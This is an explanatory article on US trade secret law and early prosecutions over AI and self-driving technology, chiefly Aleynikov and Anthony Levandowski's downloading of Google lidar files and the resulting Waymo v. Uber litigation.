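# Early prosecutions for AI trade secret theft: Waymo v. Uber, Levandowski and the Apple engineers

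## What a trade secret is and how US law punishes its theft

Trade secret theft means taking confidential business information without any right to it. In the technology industry, the person who takes it is often an employee leaving for another job. From 2017, US courts heard a series of such cases against engineers who left self-driving car and software companies with confidential files. The best known are the civil suit that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, brought against Uber, and the criminal case against Anthony Levandowski, the engineer at the centre of that suit.

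Self-driving companies held some of the most valuable commercial AI technology of the 2010s, years before most of them had anything to sell. Each had to write software that could pick out a cyclist from camera images and from lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. It also had to train that software on recorded driving, design much of the hardware, and test the cars on real roads to find failures. A rival with the right files could skip some of this work. Levandowski founded Otto after leaving Google, and UPI reported that Uber bought it within a few months for $680 million. That price is at best a rough measure of what a head start was worth, because Uber was buying engineers as well as technology.

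An AI developer has several kinds of asset to lose:

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has them and enough computing power can run it.
- Source code is the human-readable text of the programs that train a model, run it, or connect it to the rest of a product.
- Training data, for a self-driving company, means recorded drives and the labels that staff attached to them.
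- Hardware designs include lidar circuit boards and specialised chips.
- Plans and know-how take in schedules, test results, supplier terms and notes on which approaches failed.

These secrets vary in how useful they are to a thief. Stolen weights can be used almost at once, while a chip design is useless without a manufacturer. Code often depends on other code that the thief did not take. A few pages listing failed experiments may save a competitor a year. Thieves do not always target weights. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026, and prosecutors in his case described files on the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

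### What counts as a secret

Under the U.S. Code (2021), a trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or technical information, including designs, prototypes, programs and codes, in any medium. But the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

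Judges in California's federal courts can explain trade secrets to juries using a standard text, the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*. It says that a compilation of public information can be a trade secret if someone has combined the pieces in a novel way, which matters for training data. The definition does not explicitly mention model weights, but its wording is easily broad enough to cover them, as long as the developer has kept them private. Weights that a company has posted for anyone to download cannot qualify because they are not secret.

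"Reasonable measures" need not provide perfect security. Under the case law that the Ninth Circuit cites, prosecutors do not have to prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret. Unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret cannot stop someone who invents the same thing independently or works it out by taking apart a product bought in a shop.

### The two federal crimes

Congress made trade secret theft a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Prosecutors had tried to use an older law against moving stolen goods across state lines, but courts had begun to rule that it did not cover intellectual property. The 1996 act created two offences, now sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

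Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, covers ordinary commercial theft. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received the secret without authorisation. They must also prove that the defendant intended it to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 on each count. An organisation faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided.

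Because of the intent requirements, an engineer who copies files home out of carelessness, or as a keepsake, may have broken a contract but has not committed this crime. Defendants seldom state their purpose, so prosecutors usually have to argue from circumstantial evidence, such as a job offer already in hand, a burst of downloads in the last week at work, or deleted logs. They don't have to prove that a competitor used the files or even received them. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalty as the completed theft.

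Section 1831, economic espionage, is the more serious offence, with a maximum of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine for an individual. Congress raised the maximum fine from $500,000 in January 2013. Prosecutors need not prove an economic motive or harm to the owner, but they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or an agent or body it controls. A plan to help a private company abroad is not enough by itself. In August 2026 a federal judge threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that intent or knowledge, but left his seven theft convictions in place.

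### Suing instead of prosecuting

State law has long allowed companies to sue for misappropriation, the civil wrong of acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Nearly every state, including California, has adopted some version of a model law called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a federal claim alongside the state ones. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which writes briefings for Congress, described the change as a dramatic increase in the options for civil enforcement. Before the 2016 act, private owners could not sue under the Economic Espionage Act.

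The owner of the secret brings the civil case, pays for it and decides when to settle. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but the owner needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account is more likely than not. The owner does not have to prove an intent to injure. It can also sue the new employer, which is liable if it acquired or used the secret when it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. The employer is often the more important defendant because a large company can pay damages that an engineer cannot.

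In a civil case, the defendant faces court orders and damages rather than prison. The court can order the defendant to stop using the secret. It can also award the owner's losses plus any gains to the defendant not counted in those losses, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, it can award up to twice that amount in additional damages, plus lawyers' fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order officers to seize property before the defendant learns of the case. The 2016 act also gives whistleblowing employees immunity from liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employer that does not mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot collect the additional damages or lawyers' fees from an employee it failed to notify.

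The federal claim covers misappropriation only if at least one act of it took place on or after 11 May 2016. A trade secret's owner can still bring a claim over files that an employee copied before that date if someone disclosed or used them afterwards.

### How the criminal law came to cover internal software

The requirement in section 1832 about products and commerce was reworded in 2012. Before then, the secret had to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. A Wall Street case exposed the problem with that wording.

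Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system, which makes large volumes of trades in fractions of a second. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs described the case in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), an opinion of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Aleynikov earned $400,000 a year, more than any other programmer in his group of 25. In April 2009 he accepted over $1 million a year from Teza Technologies, a Chicago startup whose founder wanted a working trading system within six months, although building one from scratch usually takes a team years. At about 5:20 p.m. on his last day at Goldman, just before his going-away party, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the bank's code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then deleted the encryption program and his command history. Four weeks later, FBI agents arrested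 him at Newark airport on his way back from meetings at Teza. He had taken a laptop and a flash drive containing portions of the code on the trip.

Prosecutors brought three charges against Aleynikov. The trial judge dismissed the computer misuse charge because he had permission to use the system he copied the code from. This problem recurs in cases against insiders, whose jobs give them legitimate access. A jury convicted him on the other two charges, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

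The appeals court reversed both convictions in February 2012 and gave its reasons in April. The charge of transporting stolen goods failed because code sent over a network is not a physical thing, and storing it on a laptop later did not make it a stolen good.

The trade secret charge failed over the requirement that a product be "produced for" or "placed in" commerce. The trial judge had reasoned that Goldman's system was "produced for" commerce because its whole purpose was to trade on markets. Jacobs answered that this reading made the words "placed in" redundant, since every product sold is made for commerce in that sense. He read "placed in" to mean products already on the market and "produced for" to mean products on their way there. Section 1831 contained no such restriction, which suggested that Congress had put it into section 1832 on purpose. When the judges asked for an example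 of a product that affects commerce but would fall outside the government's reading, the government's lawyer could not name one.

Goldman never meant to sell or license its system, and its profits depended on nobody else having it. The system was therefore neither on the market nor headed for it, so taking the code was not a crime under section 1832. Perversely, a program that its owner guarded too closely to sell had less protection than one on sale. Judge Guido Calabresi accepted the reasoning but found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to exempt such conduct, and he wrote that he hoped Congress would revisit the question.

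Congress amended the law within nine months. The *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012*, which became law on 28 December 2012, replaced the old phrase with "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2013) described the act's purpose as overcoming the Aleynikov decision.

The change came too late to affect another defendant, Agrawal, who had taken similar code but printed it on paper. The same appeals court upheld his conviction in 2013, though it conceded that there might be little moral difference between him and Aleynikov. The law firm Orrick concluded in *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013) that Aleynikov was lucky to have stolen his copy electronically.

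For AI companies, the new wording matters most for software they use internally, such as simulators, data-labelling tools and the systems that train models. A company may run these for years and never sell them, but since 2012 it has been enough that the secret relates to a product or service that someone uses in commerce. A prototype car on its way to market would probably have met the old test as well, since Jacobs gave prototypes as an example of what "produced for" was meant to protect.

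### How estimated loss drives the sentence

The statutory maximums are a poor guide to the sentences defendants receive. Federal judges start from guidelines written by the US Sentencing Commission. The judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI, then uses a grid to convert these into a range of months. The judge can go above or below that range, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*.

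In theft cases, the size of the loss usually accounts for most of the offence level. For example, an engineer with no criminal record who pleads guilty to one count under section 1832 would start at a base level of 6. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2006 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* already set that level for crimes with a maximum sentence below 20 years. If the court puts the loss at $1,050,000, the loss table in force from 2015 to October 2026 adds 14 levels, as it does for any loss above $550,000 but not above $1.5 million, bringing the total to 20. A prompt guilty plea normally reduces this by 3 levels to 17, which for a first offender means 24 to 30 months instead of 33 to 41. Levandowski accepted a loss of up to $1.5 million in his plea agreement, which falls in the same band.

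The guidelines also add 2 levels if the defendant knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States, and 4 if they knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra.

The loss figure is the weak point in the sentencing calculation. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the judge need only make a reasonable estimate, and for trade secrets may consider what the information cost to develop or how much value it lost through the theft. These amounts can be very far apart because the owner of a copied file still has the original. Suppose a design cost $30 million to develop and no rival ever opened the stolen copy. If the judge uses development cost, the old loss table adds 22 levels, and a first offender convicted at trial faces 78 to 97 months. The increase could be zero, and the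 range 0 to 6 months, if the judge uses lost value instead.

Courts can also count the loss that a defendant intended, if it is greater than the actual loss. According to the Louisiana Law Blog, a federal appeals court rejected that rule in 2022 because it appeared only in the commentary to the guidelines, and the Commission moved it into the main text in 2024. Intended loss is often the only loss, as in *United States v. Yu Xue* (published on FindLaw), where a scientist stole documents from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and both sides agreed that the company had lost no money. The figure of $1,050,000 comes from another real dispute. After hearing argument in November 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the prosecutors' market-share method but settled on a lower number than theirs.

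Effective 1 November 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the minimum loss for a 14-level increase from $550,000 to $750,000, to account for inflation since 2015. Under the new thresholds, a loss of $600,000 adds 12 levels instead of 14. ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News* points out that defendants awaiting sentence might benefit from asking for a later hearing.

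### Freedom to change jobs in California

Many of the self-driving companies had their engineers in California, where employers have unusually little power to stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. A clause forbidding an engineer to join a rival for a year has no effect there, though courts in many other states would enforce it if it were reasonable. California courts have also rejected the argument, accepted in some other states, that a judge should block a move because the employee could not help using the old employer's secrets in the new job. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge may not bar someone from taking a job either, and may attach conditions to it only on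 evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

That leaves employers with confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, so the line between an employee's skills and an employer's secrets matters a great deal. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, skills and talents that an employee develops at work are not trade secrets, and the employee may take them anywhere. Specific facts that meet the definition of a trade secret remain the employer's, even if the employee has only memorised them. An engineer who learned to design lidar at Google may design lidar for Uber, but may not reproduce the unpublished layout of a particular Google circuit board. Knowledge that a certain approach does not work is hard to classify as either skill or secret.

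David Anderson, the federal prosecutor who announced the charges against Levandowski in 2019, drew the line more simply. People are free to move from job to job, he said in remarks that UPI reported, but "What we cannot do is stuff our pockets on the way out the door." Taking files is also much easier to prove than taking a design from memory, because copying a file can leave a record on the employer's servers.

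## How the files left Google's self-driving project, 2015 to 2017

Levandowski left such a record, and Judge William Alsup described what it showed in an order of 11 May 2017 in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017), eleven weeks after Waymo sued Uber. Alsup was deciding what restrictions to place on Uber before trial, so his findings were provisional and concerned what Waymo would probably prove. Levandowski had refused to answer almost all questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. He admitted the main steps only in March 2020, when he agreed to plead guilty to one count of theft.

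The files belonged to Project Chauffeur, Google's self-driving car project. They were copied before the project became a company, Waymo, in December 2016. Levandowski ran Chauffeur's lidar team.

### The downloads

Alsup found that in the summer of 2015 Levandowski told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that it would be nice to start a self-driving car company, and that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's lidar. On 3 December he used his work laptop to search Google's intranet for "chauffeur svn login" and "chauffeur svn eee setup". SVN, or Subversion, stores successive versions of files, and Chauffeur's engineers kept their circuit board drawings and other hardware designs on an SVN server. On 11 December Levandowski installed TortoiseSVN, the program employees needed to reach the server, and downloaded more than 14,000 files. The files totaled 9.7 gigabytes, including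 2 gigabytes from the lidar directories.

On 14 December he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours. On 18 December he wiped the laptop by reformatting it with a new operating system. According to Waymo's *First Amended Complaint* (2017), he then used the laptop for a few minutes and never again. Alsup found that he also exported six documents from Google Drive to a personal device on 4 and 11 January 2016. On 5 January he told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Google's lidar at his new company. He resigned without notice on 27 January.

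Prosecutors later alleged that the copying from Google Drive was larger and began earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) alleges that Levandowski downloaded at least 20 Drive files straight to his personal laptop between October 2015 and January 2016. One was a presentation on a lidar engineering problem, dated 18 December, the day he wiped his work machine. Prosecutors charged him over only 26 of the 14,000 files from the SVN server, mostly circuit designs for the lasers and receivers in several of Google's lidar models. Another seven charges concerned Drive documents, including calibration instructions, a manual for testing lidar during manufacture, and a tracking document with each team's technical goals.

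Levandowski's admissions match most of this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty To Theft*, he admitted that he downloaded about 14,000 SVN files on 11 December, moved them to his personal laptop on or about 14 December, and took at least 20 files from Google Drive.

It is much less clear where the files went next. Kendall (2017), in *Hearing offers peek at what Uber stands to lose in Waymo trial*, reported that Waymo's lawyers had found traces of all but seven of the 14,000 files on Levandowski's personal computer, where someone had deleted them the day they arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say* reported that Andy Crain, a forensic expert who testified for Waymo at the February 2018 trial, had found signs of further copies. Crain said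 that Levandowski had bundled the files and copied them to a large storage unit and to a second device that Crain could not identify. Levandowski also plugged various drives into the laptop until early February 2016. One was named NEWCO, Uber's code name for the deal to buy his startup. Crain did not have that drive, so he could not show that any Google files had reached it.

### What Google's controls checked

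Google required a password to use the server, encrypted all traffic in and out, and checked that traffic against a list of authorised people, which it audited regularly. Prosecutors said that employees had to email the server's administrator to get a username and password. Waymo said that its networks also required a second form of authentication and that staff on unrelated Google projects had no access. Alsup thought Waymo had made a strong showing that these security measures were reasonable, and Uber did not dispute this at that stage.

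These measures would have stopped a hacker without credentials, and probably a curious employee from another part of Google. But they only checked whether a person was authorised, and Levandowski, as head of the lidar team, was. Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading files in transit, but authorised users receive them in readable form. The special software was barely an obstacle either. In a list of questions that Waymo (2017) planned to ask Levandowski at trial, its lawyers asserted that he had never installed the software before and had looked up the instructions on the intranet. He could evidently use his Google Drive account from a personal laptop, so he did not need a company machine to copy the files stored there.

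A better control would have monitored what authorised users did after logging in. Sasha Zbrozek, the hardware engineer who designed the server, testified about this at the trial, as Courthouse News reported. Uber's lawyer, Arturo Gonzalez, pointed out that each login copied the whole repository to the employee's computer. Zbrozek agreed with Gonzalez that he did not know whether anyone monitored logins or downloads, and added, "But nobody monitors when you get water from the fridge either." He had told company lawyers in 2016 that hardware engineers all made full copies of the repository.

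An alarm that went off whenever someone downloaded thousands of files would therefore have gone off all the time. Levandowski's download stood out because he was a senior manager with no design work to do on the server, he used it once, and within a week he had connected a storage device and wiped the laptop. To notice that pattern in time, Google would have needed to combine the server's records with the laptop's while he still worked there. It evidently had both, since months later its investigators could date the wipe and the connection of the storage device.

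### Ten months to discovery

Google seems not to have investigated until other employees began to leave. Alsup found that the project's managers became suspicious in the summer of 2016 because of an abrupt exodus of staff to Otto, Levandowski's new company. In July John Krafcik, who ran the project, wrote to the head of human resources that two people were going to Otto and that Google needed a plan. Around October Gary Brown, a forensic security engineer at Google, found the downloads.

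The exact day is not public, but *Alarm didn't ring at Waymo before Uber was sued for theft* (Rosenblatt and Bergen, 2017) describes emails of 5 October 2016 in which an outside lawyer told Zbrozek it was "a little strange" that Levandowski had used the server only once. That was 299 days after the download and 252 days after he resigned. Uber had completed its purchase of Otto in August. If Google had checked its lidar chief's account in the week he left, it would have found the download more than six months before the deal closed.

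Zbrozek was not worried even then. He replied that a high-level manager might well look at the files once "in the misguided dream of maybe making individual contribution". He also called the data "low-value enough" that the company had considered storing it on someone else's servers. Uber emphasized these emails. At the trial Zbrozek withdrew his low estimate and testified that the server held all the electronics needed for a self-driving car. Still, he knew the system better than anyone investigating it, and the server activity alone had looked harmless to him at first.

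One weakness of Brown's investigation was that Waymo's lawyers had started it, and Brown testified that he kept only what was relevant to "what we are trying to prove". When Uber's side asked what that was, Waymo told him not to answer. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Corley (2017), in a later order in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, ruled that the answer bore directly on any bias and ordered Waymo to hand over what its lawyers had told him. Levandowski's admissions later removed most of the doubt about the downloads.

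Google may have missed an earlier warning. IEEE Spectrum reported that one of Google's suppliers called the company in 2013 because a firm named Odin Wave had ordered parts that resembled Google's own. According to the indictment, Levandowski had helped form Odin Wave, a lidar company, in 2012 without telling Google. Odin Wave later changed its name to Tyto, and Otto bought it in 2016.

### The misdirected email and the Nevada filing

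The downloads showed that Levandowski had taken files, but not that Uber had used them. Waymo got its first evidence of use by accident on 13 December 2016, when its employee William Grossman received an internal email from Gorilla Circuits, a supplier of lidar components. The email had the subject line "OTTO FILES", was also addressed to the supplier's Uber mailing list, and had drawings of a circuit board attached. Waymo said the board closely resembled the one in its own current lidar, whose design was among the files Levandowski had downloaded.

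Waymo then filed a public records request with two Nevada agencies on 3 February 2017, looking for confirmation. Six days later it had a document in which Otto told state regulators that it had developed a custom 64-laser lidar in-house. Waymo sued on 23 February, 440 days after the download.

Uber argued that Waymo should have sued in October if the matter was so urgent. Alsup rejected this argument because Uber was also arguing that Waymo still had no evidence that anyone had used the files. He held that Waymo had acted reasonably in waiting for evidence before suing.

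But the two documents were weaker evidence than Waymo first suggested. Uber wrote to Nevada in March that the vehicles Otto had tested there used only commercially available lidar. Waymo replied that the document described Spider, a lidar project that Uber had abandoned in October 2016, and Uber did not contest this. Waymo's expert witness had also predicted, from the drawings and the Nevada document, that Uber's newer lidar would use the single-lens design in Waymo's patents. When Waymo finally saw the device, it found a different design, and Alsup called the expert "flat-out wrong". Alsup did, however, find specific similarities between the two companies' circuit boards suspicious.

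### The smaller exports

Brown also found that Sameer Kshirsagar, a manager who negotiated with lidar suppliers, had exported five documents from Google Drive in June and July 2016, and that Radu Raduta, a manufacturing engineer on the lidar team, had exported three in July. Both left for Otto late that month.

In its complaint, Waymo described these exports as downloads of trade secrets but did not name either person. It said that the manager had taken supply chain information and statements of work for particular components about a month before resigning, and that the engineer had taken research on possible suppliers the same day the engineer resigned. Around the same time, according to Waymo, Otto tried to order similar lidar parts from a supplier that Waymo had spent months vetting and whose identity it kept secret.

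In a sworn statement, Kshirsagar agreed that he had exported the five documents, but said he had done so for his job at Google, kept no copies when he left, and used nothing from them at Otto or Uber. He attached his offer letters from both companies, which forbade him to bring or use another company's confidential information.

The logs are consistent with either version. They can show which account exported which document and when, but a manager who deals with suppliers has good reason to open files about them, and resigning a month later does not change that reason. They also do not show whether the person still had the copy on leaving. Proving theft would require further evidence, such as a surviving copy on a personal device or evidence that Otto had relied on the contents. Alsup did not decide whether Kshirsagar was telling the truth, and the judge's order to return files covered only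 those that Levandowski had downloaded.

### Uber's explanations for the main download

Levandowski offered no explanation during the civil case, but Uber's lawyers did. In a June 2017 filing, Uber said it believed he had taken the files to make sure Google paid him a $120 million bonus (Reuters, *Uber Says It Never Told Levandowski to Take Waymo's Files*, 2017). According to Business Insider's *Uber says its former engineer had a good reason*, the bonus depended on the value of the self-driving project, and Uber claimed in July that Google had shown a "grudging attitude" towards paying it.

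The timing gives this some support, because part of the bonus was due in October 2015 and Google did not pay it until late December, after the download. But Uber never explained how circuit board designs would help him collect the money. In a filing quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo pointed instead to a meeting on 11 December, earlier on the day of the download, between Uber executives, Levandowski and his future co-founder Lior Ron to discuss lidar.

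By September, Gonzalez was suggesting that the download might have been an accident, because the server sent everything to anyone who logged in for the first time. This is hard to reconcile with the bonus theory, in which Levandowski took the files on purpose. Alsup was unconvinced, saying, "He's the head guy, and suddenly he becomes a dumbo". Uber repeated the argument at trial, where its lawyers called the downloads automatic and meaningless (Bayles, 2018, *Smoking Gun Or Red Herring*).

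Zbrozek's evidence about routine full copies makes the accident theory a fair explanation for the number of files. The accident theory does not explain why Levandowski moved them to his own laptop three days later, or why he chose documents from Google Drive one at a time. The bonus theory better explains the Drive files. Google had tied the bonus to technical milestones, and the tracking document he downloaded on 11 January 2016 recorded the project's technical goals, so it might well have been useful in a dispute over pay. But he later admitted taking that document to benefit himself and Uber.

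## Waymo v. Uber in court, 2017 to 2018

Waymo sued Uber and two companies that Levandowski had founded, Ottomotto and Otto Trucking. It did not sue Levandowski, whom it was pursuing separately in private arbitration. Uber tried to move the lawsuit into arbitration too, which would have taken it away from a jury. It relied on a clause in Levandowski's employment agreements with Google. Alsup refused, and an appeals court agreed with him in September 2017. The court ruled this way because Uber was not a party to those agreements and Waymo's allegations did not depend on them, according to the law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* (2017).

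The case was therefore about what Uber had done. Waymo could prove every one of Levandowski's downloads and still lose.

### Proving use as well as taking

Waymo sued under California and federal law, which define misappropriation in much the same way. Waymo had to show that Levandowski took the files, that particular information in them was a trade secret, that Uber acquired or used that information, and that Uber knew or should have known where it came from.

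Server logs can prove that an employee took files, but they don't show what a new employer's engineers did afterwards. To prove use, the owner has to compare the two companies' designs and address the possibility that the second company developed the same design independently, which is legal. The files may never reach the new employer's systems, because an engineer can look up a measurement on a laptop at home and bring only the number to work. Alsup thought such use might be "virtually untraceable", because Uber could attribute any sudden progress to Levandowski's talent.

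Uber relied on this gap in its defence. It said its searches had found none of the 14,000 files on its servers, and that its engineers had developed their lidar independently. Alsup noticed that this account barely mentioned Levandowski, although Uber had bought his company and put him in charge of its self-driving programme, reporting directly to the chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Uber could find no document showing that it had kept him out of lidar design. It also did not produce a written promise from him not to use Google's information, although it had one from Kshirsagar, the supplier manager.

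### The order of 11 May 2017

In March 2017 Waymo asked for an injunction barring Uber from using Waymo's trade secrets until the trial. Alsup decided the request on 11 May, after a few weeks of hurried evidence-gathering. He had offered to delay the hearing by two months, which he guessed would give Waymo 25 percent more evidence, but Waymo's lawyers preferred to keep the date.

Alsup called the evidence that Levandowski had taken the files compelling. The evidence that Uber knew was also strong. Two weeks before Levandowski resigned, Uber executives were preparing a list of milestones for his new company. One of them, John Bares, said the list set a high bar, but so did the money Levandowski was asking for. By 29 January 2016, two days after Levandowski resigned, Uber was receiving his confidential legal communications under a joint defence agreement, in anticipation of a lawsuit. Alsup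 concluded that Uber probably knew, or at least should have known, that Levandowski had kept Google's files.

Waymo was less successful in showing that Uber had used its trade secrets. A plaintiff seeking an injunction before trial normally must show that it is likely to win. Federal courts in California also accept a weaker showing, "serious questions going to the merits", if the plaintiff faces irreparable harm and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. Alsup relied on this weaker test and found that Waymo had met it for only a few of the 121 trade secrets it listed.

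Part of the problem was how Waymo had written its list of trade secrets. Every company designing a lidar faces the same trade-offs. Waymo was entitled to claim the specific solution it had chosen, but many entries claimed a whole family of solutions, which in Alsup's view would have given Waymo a monopoly over general engineering principles.

In the first entry on the list, for example, Waymo claimed any lidar circuit board with a certain feature between its light sources. The public version of the order blacks out the feature, but Alsup's explanation of the optics suggests it was uneven spacing. A laser behind a lens lights one spot in the scene ahead, and the laser's position determines where the spot falls. Suppose the lens points straight ahead from 2 metres above a flat road, with the lasers 10 centimetres behind it. A laser 20 millimetres from the lens's centre line hits the road 10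 metres away. If four lasers sit at even intervals, at 20, 15, 10 and 5 millimetres, their spots land at about 10, 13, 20 and 40 metres, so very few fall on the distant road. To space the spots evenly, at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, the designer has to put the lasers closer and closer together, at 20, 10, 6.7 and 5 millimetres.

Anyone who understands a camera can work out the supposed secret, which Alsup called "Optics 101". He held that such principles are part of a technical employee's general knowledge. Waymo said it had taken six months to find the best layout for its own board, yet it did not limit its claim to that layout. Alsup suspected that this was a tactic to make the claim broad enough to cover Uber's board even if the two layouts turned out to differ.

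Another entry, on how the laser diodes sit on the circuit board, survived because Waymo narrowed it. A diode can stick out over the edge, stop short of it or sit flush, and engineers generally know the advantages of each. Waymo gave up its claim to a whole category of placements and claimed only the exact placement in its current lidar, which it said had taken months of trial and error. Uber's new lidar, Fuji, had exactly the same placement. Gaetan Pennecot, an Uber engineer, testified that the choice had little importance and "was easy to type". Alsup did not believe this, and Uber had no better explanation.

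A single match like this is fairly weak evidence of copying. If the value was simply convenient to type, two teams could have chosen it independently, and Alsup accepted that further evidence might show the placement to be common knowledge. But Fuji and Waymo's lidar also shared a configuration of circuit boards and diodes that nobody had found in any other device. Two matches are harder to explain as coincidence, particularly when the head of the programme had the drawings.

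Waymo wanted Alsup to fill the remaining gaps in its evidence by drawing inferences from Levandowski's refusal to answer questions, but Alsup declined. He did not need an inference to find that Levandowski probably still had the files, because nobody had offered any evidence that Levandowski had returned them. He also would not infer that Uber had used each secret on the list, because Waymo had already inspected Uber's lidar and questioned its engineers without finding evidence that it had.

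He therefore did not bar Uber from using any of the alleged secrets, even the ones that Fuji seemed to share. Doing so would have disrupted Uber's lidar work out of proportion to what Waymo had shown so far. The order was aimed at the files and at Levandowski instead:

- Uber had to use all its authority over Levandowski and its other staff to get the files back to Waymo by 31 May.
- It had to take him off lidar and keep him from discussing the subject with its employees and suppliers.
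- By 23 June it had to account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files, when, and for what purpose. Keyword searches of its servers would not be enough, so it also had to interview staff.
- By the same date it had to hand over a log of every communication in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to anyone at Uber or its suppliers.
- Waymo's lawyers and one expert could inspect all of Uber's lidar work, and a court-appointed special master would check that Uber complied.

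Waymo had to post a $5 million bond in return. The ban on Levandowski's lidar work had little effect on Uber, which had already moved him off lidar shortly before the hearing. The accounting was probably more useful to Waymo, because it required Uber to investigate what Waymo could not see.

On the same day, in *Order of Referral to United States Attorney*, Alsup (2017) asked federal prosecutors to investigate a possible theft of trade secrets. He took no position in the one-page referral on whether they should bring charges. They indicted Levandowski in August 2019.

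### Levandowski's silence and the Stroz report

The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination applies even in a civil lawsuit if a person's answers might lead to prosecution. Levandowski first invoked it in this case on 29 March 2017. He refused to testify or hand over documents, which left Waymo without the most obvious witness to what had happened to the files.

Alsup pointed out, however, that a private employer could tell an employee to return the files or lose his job without violating the Fifth Amendment. In April Uber's in-house lawyer Angela Padilla had demanded two personal laptops that Levandowski used for Uber work, and he had refused to hand them over. Uber later cited this refusal as one reason for firing him. His own lawyers searched what they said were the same laptops and reported finding none of the files, but Waymo never got to examine the machines.

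Waymo eventually got much of Levandowski's account from another source, a forensic investigation that Uber had commissioned before buying Otto. In March 2016, lawyers for Uber and Ottomotto hired the firm Stroz Friedberg to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept confidential Google information. Its investigators interviewed all five and collected data from 53 devices and online accounts. Levandowski had good financial reasons to be frank, since the deal might fall through if he was not, and he might have to repay Uber's costs if he lied.

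At a closed hearing on 29 March 2017, Uber's lawyers disclosed that the report existed but refused to produce it. In June, Magistrate Judge Corley ordered them to produce it, and Alsup upheld that order on 21 June (*Order Denying Motions for Relief from Judge Corley's Nondispositive Pretrial Order*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017). Levandowski then appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in patent cases. A three-judge panel rejected his appeal on 13 September in an opinion by Wallach, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017).

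Levandowski mainly argued that he, Uber and Otto had a common interest in preparing for a lawsuit by Google, so anything he told Stroz was confidential. The courts answered that a common interest lets people share material that is already privileged without losing the privilege, but cannot create a privilege. Attorney-client privilege covers what clients tell lawyers to get legal advice. The firms that hired Stroz represented Uber and Ottomotto, not Levandowski, and he gave the interview because the terms of the deal required it.

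Uber separately claimed that the report was protected as preparation for a lawsuit. A party loses that protection if it shares the document with an adversary, and the judges held that Uber had done so. Uber was investigating Levandowski while deciding whether to buy his company, so their interests conflicted. The Fifth Amendment did not help Levandowski either, because the court was compelling Uber and Stroz, not him, to produce the report.

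### What the Stroz investigators found

Stroz Friedberg's *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation*, dated 5 August 2016, reports that Levandowski's personal laptop held about 50,000 Google emails. He had told the investigators that it held few if any, and they thought it "difficult to believe" that he had not known how much he had kept. The laptop also held a spreadsheet of weekly updates on the Google project, last opened on 24 February 2016, four weeks after he resigned.

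The investigators also found many deletions. On 14 December 2015, about 24,000 files and folders from a directory called "chauffeur-svn" were moved to the laptop's trash, and another 20,000 items followed on 9 February 2016. On 1 March Levandowski texted someone about deleting messages every night, and on 22 March, at Stroz's office, he tried to empty the laptop's trash, which was already empty. Stroz acknowledged that many of the deletions might have been good-faith attempts to get rid of material he had no right to keep. But by March he knew that investigators were going to preserve his data, and they thought he should have let them deal with the material.

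Levandowski said he had found five discs at home containing source code, laser files and other engineering documents from the Google project. He told Uber executives about them on 11 March 2016. By his account, Cameron Poetzscher, the head of corporate development, told him to preserve the discs, while Kalanick wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Uber later gave a more favourable version in a court filing reported by Fortune (2017), saying that Kalanick had emphatically told Levandowski that Uber did not want any such information.

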